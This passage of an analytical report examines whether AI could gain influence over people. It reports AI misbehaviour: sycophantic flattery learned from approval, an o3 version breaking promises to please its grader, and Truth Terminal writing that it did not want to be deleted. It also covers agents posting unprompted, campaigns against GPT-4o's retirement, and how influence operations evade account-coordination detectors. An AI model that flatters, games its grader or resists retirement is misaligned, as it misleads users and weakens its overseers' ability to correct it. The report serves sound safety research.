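Later work suggests that targeting depends on whether the model can tell users apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the share of forum-blamed posters whom the model cleared by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty did little to reduce this effect. The share cleared rose by 11 points among blamed posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points among those who made no request.

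When the model could see during training what each user wanted, it mostly targeted users instead. It sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore be more likely to learn targeting than one that doesn't, although nobody has tested this on a commercial product.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what real users reward. It analysed conversations with Claude, including more than 500,000 that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, moral judgments or decisions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a theory that someone was persecuting them. Ratings were above average even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were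 well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, and often regretted it. Users evidently give low ratings to bad influence when they notice it, but people who hold a false belief don't realise it is false.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Companies also don't have to train on raw ratings. They can use a preference model, which scores answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to invite harmful influence. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often such influence occurred.

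Rewarding a chatbot for long conversations might be riskier. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to go on longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, claimed to be sentient or told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. This is only a correlation, and users who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. But a chatbot rewarded for long conversations would still learn from the correlation.

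### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter people too much. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

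OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The company had no test for flattery at that stage, and the update did well on its other tests. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers said the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and finished the release on April 25. Three days later, it began restoring the previous version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that OpenAI had tested several versions on users. According to four employees, the winning version also made people more likely to come back every day. Engagement may have favoured flattery twice, first through the ratings used in training and then when OpenAI chose which version to release. A company that never trained on engagement could still end up with a manipulative model if it kept choosing the version that brought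 the most people back.

This is the best real-world evidence that rewarding approval can change how a widely used AI treats people. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

Flattering people is also different from manipulating them toward a goal. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how agreeable answers could keep a person talking and revealing private worries, which an AI could then use to steer them toward a hidden objective. The paper calls this a possible mechanism and says that existing studies don't establish the whole sequence. A chatbot that agrees with everyone also pushes people in opposite directions, since it encourages both socialists and libertarians in their views. That could do a lot of harm without giving anyone power over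 either group.

Users forced a quick but partial correction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. In August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, but that it also watched whether they returned. In October, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target gives the company a reason to tolerate some flattery, though it doesn't have to lead to any, since people also return to a product that works.

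### Models that work out what the grader wants

Training on approval might give a model nothing more than a habit of flattery. But a model might also learn to work out what its grader wants and then do that, and such a model could find new tactics when the grader changed. (A grader is the process that scores a model's answers, usually another program.)

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

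The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well.

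This graded training targeted general ability, not engagement, and involved no audience. If the tendency carried over to a model that a platform scored on clicks, the model might try whatever it believed would get clicks, including tactics it had never practised. That is conjecture, and safety training might weaken the tendency. The test also can't distinguish a model that simply pursues high scores from a scheming one, which pursues them to protect some other aim from further training.

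### Whether an AI has sought public influence unprompted

No publicly documented case up to early December 2026 appears to show an AI trying on its own initiative to win a public following or change public opinion, though some incidents come close in some respects.

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh tried to turn readers against him, but its goal was to get its code accepted, and it is unclear how much its owner's instructions contributed to the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a public German-language site about coding, starting in mid-May 2026. Fortune (2026) called it the agents' own message board, which suggests that they were mostly writing for one another. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos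 also published details of its work on public websites without being asked. It chose obscure sites, which makes it less likely that it was seeking an audience.

The lack of a clear case is some evidence that today's models don't often seek influence openly. Many people now run agents that can post online, and an agent that started a political movement in its own name would soon attract reporters. The lack of a case is much weaker evidence against covert attempts, because an account an AI ran for its own reasons would look just like one it ran for a government.

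Developers also concentrate on dangers other than influencing the public. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview examines six main ways the model might cause serious harm, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code and escaping the company's control. Public influence is not among the six, though the report has a section on other pathways.

Outsiders rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathered 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Other companies' models may have behaved just as badly without anyone publishing the details. OpenAI knew about the DseWiki edits for weeks before researchers exposed them, and said it hadn't disclosed them because they resembled incidents it had already shared. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas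 Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover such events.

Even a thorough search could miss rare behaviour. If developers carefully checked 100,000 agents and found none seeking public influence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, because a search of that size would miss behaviour that rare about one time in twenty. At that rate, ten million similar agents would include about 300 that sought public influence.

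## Whether AI-run accounts have reached real audiences

AI-run accounts that serve governments and companies are much better documented than any an AI might run for its own reasons. AI developers, platforms and journalists have exposed dozens of influence operations that used AI, and have usually tried to find out who saw the material. Most of it reached few people. The operations that reached a large audience usually did so because a radio station, newspaper or politician repeated their message.

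### How investigators rate reach

Investigators rarely know whether an operation changed anyone's mind, so they look at how far its material spread. Many use a six-category scale that Nimmo (2020) designed in *The Breakout Scale* for outside observers who can't be sure what the operators wanted. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's October 2026 report and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers nine influence operations.

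| Category | How far the operation has spread | A case that used AI |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 posts in Kenya, many praising a minister |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | About 70 fake news sites with matching X accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Invented news videos for villagers in Bangladesh |
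| Four | Beyond social media, into the press or broadcasting | Radio scripts in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it or respond to it | A fake email to schools in Peru |
| Six | A change of policy, some other concrete action, or a call for violence | OpenAI has never rated an operation this high |

The scale counts the barriers an operation crosses, not the people it reaches. A network that stays on YouTube can't rise above Category Two even if millions watch it, while one politician's comment can put an operation in Category Five. A high rating also doesn't show that the operation changed anyone's behavior. According to SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), showing that would require comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. None of these ratings includes such a comparison. Russia's 2016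 Twitter campaign reached a wide audience without any measurable effect on votes.

Raters also have to use judgment. Anthropic put the Central African operation in Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day, although Russia's Wagner Group had founded the station. It put an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, in Category Two, although the movement's own television and radio channels carried the material. Local news outlets also picked up the Central African stories, which may explain the difference, but another rater could reasonably have placed the two operations closer together.

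*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a broader criticism, that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works less well for others. In the People's Mojahedin case, for example, the operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold political conversations with his contacts from a clone of his account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The conversations reached few people (the operators sent one invented headline to just over 30 contacts), but those people already trusted the man they thought was writing. An AI that needed a few helpers would probably gain more from such contacts than from thousands of followers.

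### Campaigns that agents ran from start to finish

The campaigns that the New York Times investigation exposed in September 2026 come closest to being fully AI-run, because agents handled every stage once the operators had started them. US officials and researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states, and two Israeli ones to private companies. Only the Iranian campaign has a published audience figure. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, its accounts gained nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year while spreading popular memes and hostile comments about the Republican Party.

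Nobody has published how many of the campaign's 80,000 followers were people, or how many accounts they were divided among. Fake accounts often follow one another to look popular. People may also have followed for the memes and ignored the politics. The campaign probably got some real attention, but there is no evidence yet that it changed anyone's views.

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, was behind one of the Israeli campaigns. Its agents ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. In The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, co-founder Maor Sellek called the work defensive research into how people could misuse such models. He said the company had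 bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that the agents had not been very successful at boosting engagement.

A company in this position has an obvious reason to play down its results, and a US security official said instead that the agents created thousands of accounts themselves. But if Sellek's figures are right, nine in ten of the accounts were useless. Access may therefore be harder to gain and keep than the low price of fake accounts suggests.

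The officials who called the campaigns crude were judging some of the first attempts of this kind. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, expects more such campaigns and thinks agents can blend in better than older bots. The Iranian accounts were active before the strongest models of late 2026 came out, so their modest results are weak evidence of what a well-run campaign could do now.

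### Fake accounts and real outlets

Anthropic's report describes two large networks of accounts that seem to have reached hardly anyone. A French advertising agency ran one of them and changed sides depending on who was paying. It used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for roughly 70 invented news sites. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments to promote the sites. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response from real people, and Anthropic saw no sign that the material had spread beyond the network. The agency had designed the articles to rank well in search engines, so some readers may have found them without leaving a like or a reply.

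The other network belonged to a platform that an Istanbul technology company sold as a service, mainly for use in Malaysia. The platform had about 1,000 fake X accounts and used census data and millions of voter records to plan messages for each of the country's 222 constituencies. Users could choose how many artificial views a politician's account got. Anthropic saw one request for a million views in support of the prime minister, though nobody has shown that he or his office made it. The platform's dashboard attributed millions of likes and views for a senior official to the fake accounts, but Anthropic could not verify the numbers and found no spread into real communities.

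Artificial views don't persuade anyone directly, because no voter sees the post. They might still make a politician seem popular to people who notice the view count. They are also easy to sell, because a client who sees a million views can't tell how many came from people.

The Central African operation used Claude too, but its operator had a radio station. Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group set up in 2017, broadcasts in Bangui, the capital. The operator, a Russian speaker, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped the operator decide which staff to keep. AI saved the operator work, but the station existed years before Claude did, so its audience can't be attributed to AI.

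In a similar case, four people used Claude to prepare material that went out through Russian state media outlets such as Sputnik and RT. One Telegram post matching the material had about 2,000 views, and other text went on air. Anthropic concluded that operations reached their largest real audiences when state media distributed the material.

The Iranian operation with seven invented authors allows a closer comparison, because the same people used the same AI to produce both articles and batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found relatively few likes, views or replies for the comments, whereas one outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two, according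 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The ratings add little here, because any article in an established outlet puts an operation in Category Four by definition. The comparison of audiences is also less clear than it looks, because an outlet's followers are only potential readers. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the articles also often drew few comments or reactions. Still, an article in a publication people already read had a chance of being noticed. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

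### The operation that reached Category Five

OpenAI's October report also covers a Russian operation in Latin America, the first the company has placed in Category Five. The operators claimed in internal reports that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the local education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish outlet then picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

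This is a remarkable result for one fake email, but fake social media accounts seem to have contributed little to it. AI was not central to the operation either. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. They also ran a supposed research centre whose employees in Latin America apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Those employees produced most of the centre's published research themselves.

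Other fakes from the operation drew official denials. Johnson reports that during anti-government protests in Bolivia, the operators released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. The denial suggests officials expected some people to believe the clip, but it doesn't show how many did.

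The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against taking their claims at face value. People who run propaganda have good reason to exaggerate, because their bosses can't easily check whether the money achieved anything. In the Lima case, the press coverage and the politician's reaction are public, but it is less certain how much the email contributed to them, because the operators are the main source for that claim.

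Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years and found that those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This fits the view that established outlets still control much of the distribution. But it doesn't prove that switching to newspapers would have helped the weaker operations, since operators who can fool an editor may be better at their work.

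OpenAI's highest ratings have also risen over time. None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from May 2024, scored above Category Two. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, from August 2026, exposed accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the campaign's reach as modest and gives OpenAI's rating as the low end of Category Three. The institute has disputed press coverage of the OpenAI report. Better AI may not explain the rise to Category Five, because the operation rated Five used AI mostly for paperwork and the published cases are too few to show a trend.

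### More material, but few more readers

Earlier research found a similar gap between what AI-assisted operations publish and what people read. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed well-documented Russian, Chinese and pro-Indian operations for Graphika in November 2025. They found mostly low-quality material with obvious faults, such as presenters whose lips didn't match their words and articles that still contained instructions to the AI. They had once expected AI to make propaganda more convincing. Judging by engagement, these operations had limited success in reaching real people.

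The Russian network CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts got little engagement, yet the French government agency that tracks foreign interference judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. These findings could both be right, because if a popular account repeats a story without linking to the fake site where it began, most of the audience won't be counted in the original post's engagement.

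View counts can also make an audience look larger or more interested than it is. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels, promoted China with AI voices reading scripts over stock footage. By 2023 it had published more than 4,500 videos and gained 120 million views, or about 27,000 per video. The Russian-linked operation Stop News had far fewer. OpenAI found that it had about 255,000 views across 50 videos on its YouTube channel and 172 followers on its main X account. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say that Shadow Play also failed to win much organic engagement, meaning reactions from real users who came to the videos without artificial promotion. A large view count with little response might come from bots, bored viewers or YouTube's recommendations, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

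AI propaganda probably goes unread for reasons besides poor quality. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. After the site started using AI in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found these articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. But the researchers gave participants the articles to read, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra articles brought the site more readers.

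Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a far more ambitious system. The company claims to use AI to collect data on people, profile them and write messages to suit each one, on a large scale. Pamir Consulting, an American firm, alleges that GoLaxy is linked to the Chinese military. When Graphika published its report, its researchers had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one in the documents. Companies sometimes promise clients more than their products can do, so the documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it had built. The agent-run campaigns of 2026 automated part of this work, but nobody has shown that they tailored messages to individuals.

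### Operations that nobody caught

Investigators can only describe the operations they catch. If they catch clumsy operators more often than skilled ones, the published cases will make AI-run accounts look less effective than they are.

Suppose there are 90 clumsy operations and 10 skilled ones, and investigators catch 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones. They will find 72 clumsy operations and one skilled one. Anyone relying on their reports would think one operation in 73 was skilled, although the true share is one in ten. The nine skilled operations they missed could have a larger audience than all the others combined.

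The way AI developers find operations adds to this problem. Anthropic often sees what people ask Claude to write before anyone publishes it, and it banned several of the accounts before their operators had built an audience. The French network, for instance, might have gained readers if it had lasted longer. Anthropic has to rely on public reporting and data from other companies to find out what happens to the material once it is online. Operators who run downloadable models on their own computers don't appear in an AI developer's records at all, so platforms or intelligence agencies have to find them.

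Other kinds of selection make the published cases look more impressive. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which it does not consider typical. Journalists, rivals and fact-checkers are also more likely to notice an operation that reaches millions of people than an account with 12 followers. When a politician repeats a false story, someone will usually try to find out where it came from.

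It is hard to say which effect is stronger. A very large campaign that kept repeating the same false story would probably be noticed before long, but one that slightly changed the tone of a thousand local groups might stay hidden, because there would be no single story to trace. The lack of known successes is therefore fairly good evidence that AI accounts have not yet spread many sensational falsehoods to a mass audience unnoticed, but much weaker evidence that they have not influenced people slowly and quietly.

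### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Experiments avoid this selection problem, because the researchers know about every account they run. The best-known example is also a serious breach of research ethics. For about four months, ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to the author of a reply that changes their mind.

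*Can AI Change Your View?*, a 2025 draft, compared three versions of the AI. The first received only the post it was answering, and about 17% of its comments earned deltas. The second also received guesses about the post's author, such as age, gender and politics, which another AI had drawn from that person's Reddit history. About 18% of its comments earned deltas. The third had learned from earlier comments that won deltas, and about 9% of its comments earned them, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The personal information made almost no difference, as in the larger experiments with paid participants.

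The researchers never asked the forum's users for consent, but told the AI that the users had given it. Some of the researchers' accounts had false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's moderators complained when they learned of the experiment, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish its results.

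Those results have several weaknesses. People in this forum have asked to hear opposing arguments, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta. Many of the human commenters had probably written only a line or two in passing, so the AI's lead over them doesn't show that it would beat someone who was trying hard. Nobody knows how long the changes of mind lasted. The AI also invented personal histories, and their effect can't be separated from that of its arguments. For example, a comment on sexual violence may persuade people mainly because they believe its author survived it.

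But the experiment is much better evidence about whether people notice AI accounts. According to the draft, no user of the forum ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments. Reddit later said that its systems had detected many of the accounts, though enough of them remained to keep posting for months. Ordinary readers evidently can't be expected to recognise a well-written AI comment, even in a forum whose users enjoy finding faults in arguments.

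The bots that gave awards to Reddit users in the 2026 experiment had no such success, but they approached people who had not asked for anything. In r/changemyview, people had asked for replies, and the AI gave detailed ones. An AI account may therefore do much better when it joins a conversation people want to have than when it interrupts them.

### What holds such accounts back

Platforms look for coordination because a single fake account may look normal. Accounts run by one operator often have something in common that unrelated people's accounts would not, such as when they were opened, which computers they use or when they post. On September 11, 2025, the French agency's websites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The sites also used the same hosting, and the operator had created most of the commenting accounts in June and July.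 Together, these signs let Anthropic connect about 70 seemingly independent newsrooms to one account.

Agents that vary their wording and timing could remove some of these signs, as the theory of AI swarms predicts. They can't easily remove all of them, because accounts that serve one goal eventually have to support the same people or claims. But real people coordinate too, and a group of football fans, trade unionists or parents trying to save a school may all post the same message on the same evening.

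When fake accounts are rare, many of the accounts a detector flags will be real. Suppose that 1% of a million accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It will catch 9,000 fake accounts and flag 19,800 real ones, so more than two thirds of the accounts it flags will belong to real people. A platform that deleted them all would face thousands of justified complaints. It could have staff check each case, which is slow, or raise the threshold for flagging and miss more of the fakes.

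Identity checks could make fake accounts more expensive. Many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number, but online shops sell these confirmations. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices. In the year to July 2025, one confirmation cost about $0.26 on average with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. At those prices, confirming 10,000 accounts would cost $2,600 with American numbers and $49,300 with Japanese ones. A government could afford either sum, but the Japanese price might deter a small firm.

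A platform could ask for a passport instead. That would stop many more fake accounts, but it would also shut out people who have no documents and people who would be in danger if their government learned their names, such as Iranian dissidents. A passport also wouldn't guarantee that its owner writes the posts, because people can rent out their accounts or let an AI agent run them.

Platforms also have mixed incentives to remove fake engagement, because it brings in revenue and the people who buy artificial views may be politicians or brands that the platform wants to keep. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had estimated internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. The estimate covers advertising rather than fake accounts, but it shows that removing harmful activity can cost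 a platform significant revenue.

Tolerating fake accounts can also cost a platform money, because advertisers want to reach people who can buy things and will pay less if they learn that software is viewing their ads. Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter in 2022 partly because he thought the company had understated how many of its accounts were fake. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove fakes that advertisers or investors might notice, but less reason to look for those that pass as active customers.

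Better policing of accounts would also do little to stop the operations that spread furthest. The Central African operator had a radio station, and the Russians in Lima needed only an email address. The seven Iranian authors had to convince editors, who could have asked a new freelancer for a video call or contacted a previous employer. AI can help fake both, but preparing a convincing person for every editor who checked would be much more work than opening another thousand accounts.

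## Whether people have acted on an AI's behalf

The argument that an AI could gain power through people depends most on whether they would act for it, because followers who do nothing are of no practical use to it. A campaign that changes what people think of a law gains nothing unless they also vote, protest or pay. Some writers compare a persuasive AI to dictators, who rose because their followers marched, fought and obeyed. Experiments provide little evidence of whether people would act for an AI, because participants risk so little (in the charity study, part of a £1 bonus). But since 2024, people have sent money to an AI's account and campaigned to save a model without any researcher asking them to.

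### Truth Terminal

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Truth Terminal, an AI on X that received $50,000 from a billionaire. Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, opened the account in the summer of 2024 for a language model he had trained on his own conversations with Claude. According to a profile in Pirate Wires, he had wanted an AI copy of himself, but a coding mistake filled the training data with remarks that had made Claude refuse to answer. The model wrote crude jokes, promoted a mock religion based on an obscene picture from the early internet, and wrote that it didn't want to be deleted. The account gained 8,000 followers in its first week.

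One of them was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who offered it a grant. Ettinger recounts in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...* that the account replied with a list of needs, including a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, someone with no known connection to Ayrey created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on the account's posts. The account endorsed GOAT, whose total value peaked at $1.3 billion on paper. Promoters of other coins sent the account tokens too, and admirers began to call it the first AI millionaire.

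Ayrey has said that the model "writes all of its own tweets". But in the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explained that he chooses among the continuations the model produces. He also told Pirate Wires that there were things he didn't let it post. His choices may have contributed a lot to the account's success. If a model writes ten jokes and a person publishes only the best one, readers will think the model is funnier than it is.

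Ayrey also controlled the money and could have shut the model down at any time. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that in October 2024 he said he controlled the wallet, which he was planning to move to a legal entity. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the $50,000 to a person, and that both men were playing along with a good story.

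The people who sent tokens mostly had something to gain. Suppose a promoter creates a coin, holds 100 million units and sends 10 million of them to Truth Terminal. The gift costs almost nothing, because nobody wants the coin yet. If one post from the account raises the price to a cent, the promoter's remaining 90 million units are worth $900,000 on paper. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes how promoters tried to steer the account toward their own coins. The account once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. It is hard to say that the AI was using the people in these exchanges.

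The traders were not very loyal either. They had bought GOAT because of a story about an AI, and many sold when they began to doubt it. On October 20, 2024, the account misspelled a word, which some followers took as a sign that a human was writing the posts. GOAT lost nearly 60% of its value before partly recovering.

One sceptic whom Ettinger quotes said that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone". That is probably right, although the model did write a list of goals when it had about 8,500 followers. The list included getting more computing power and launching a token to raise $5 million, along with planting forests and writing fart jokes. There is no sign that the model took any steps toward a launch beyond posting, and it later got a token that it had not launched.

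Ayrey did the most for Truth Terminal. He told CIP that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf through its humour and "stickiness", a rare first-hand report of a person feeling recruited by an AI. But he had made the model and owned 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000, so he had good reasons to keep it going whether or not it had persuaded him.

Ayrey later added a filter that reduced the account's dealings with cryptocurrency promoters. In January 2025 he set up a foundation through which human custodians can sign contracts for the AI. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that some of the account's holdings of another joke coin were sold that month to an anonymous buyer, and that the foundation is meant as a step toward making the AI autonomous. By then the account had a large sum of money set aside for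 its own stated projects, which few AI agents have had, though people still had to sign for it.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Thousands of people have objected to OpenAI retiring GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update the company had withdrawn in April 2025. An AI that wanted to survive would need people to object in this way when its makers tried to retire it.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, users were posting petitions and testimonials under #keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back within days, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to adapt their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1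 and GPT-5.2.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business. Many others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and some users may have exaggerated their grief to get the company to give in.

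OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, the campaign to keep the model had become better organised. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called for a mass cancellation of subscriptions and advertised an archive of more than 1,070 testimonials. Users mailed handwritten letters to San Francisco and posted videos of themselves crying. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some tried to build their own versions of the model. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026.

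This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The campaign objected, fairly, that most users were on the free version and couldn't choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. But that would still be a small minority, and even a large minority of customers can't make a company run a model it wants to retire.

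Wu calculates that GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default for the first 451. The first protest therefore kept it there for about 190 more days, minus the few days it was gone. Software developers kept some access for longer because OpenAI left the model available through the API, which lets other programs use it (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). Four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the API version that most resembled the one in ChatGPT.

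*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" seems to have had a similar worry when he called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

The protests could have happened without GPT-4o intending them. Training on users' approval favours answers people like, and people defend things they like. In 1985 Coca-Cola changed its recipe, angry customers wrote and telephoned, and the company brought the old drink back within three months. The drink couldn't plan anything, but GPT-4o could have discussed its retirement with users and helped them write their petitions. A model trying to avoid retirement might have urged them to protest. The studies by Wu and Lai cover public posts and not private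 conversations, so they can't show whether GPT-4o ever did. The press release alleges that OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive, which would mean the company could use GPT-4o to argue for its own replacement.

Companies could end up with models that are hard to retire, even if neither the companies nor the models aim for that. Suppose a company withdraws ten models and brings back only the two whose users protest most. The surviving models would be the ones users are most attached to.

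The campaign's most consequential demand was for OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware could use to run it. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition, made the same demand. OpenAI retired the model without releasing the weights. If it had released them, no company could have switched GPT-4o off. The supporters made this demand because they missed the chatbot, but it is about the most that an AI trying to escape its makers' control could ask of them.

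### People who spread a chatbot's persona

Some users have gone beyond defending a model and helped spread text it wrote. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. After long conversations, usually with GPT-4o, these people believed that a distinct persona had awakened in their chatbot. They posted its manifestos, argued for AI rights and published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also saved "spores", texts meant to revive the persona if a company changed or removed the model.

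Lopez found the cases by searching through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and noticed that such cases became much more common around April 2025. This method can show that the behaviour exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because Lopez looked for people who posted such material and had no count of those who had similar conversations and posted nothing. It also rarely shows whether an idea came from the user or the chatbot. A user interested in mysticism may have asked for a prophet, and the chatbot may have complied. Other users may have been role-playing.

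Raymond Douglas, one of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment argument, discussed the comparison with parasites in *Persona Parasitology* (2026). He argued that if something is replicating, it is the underlying idea, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A chain letter spreads in a similar way. It may promise good luck to people who copy it and bad luck to those who don't, and versions with a more effective threat spread further even though the letter has no intentions.

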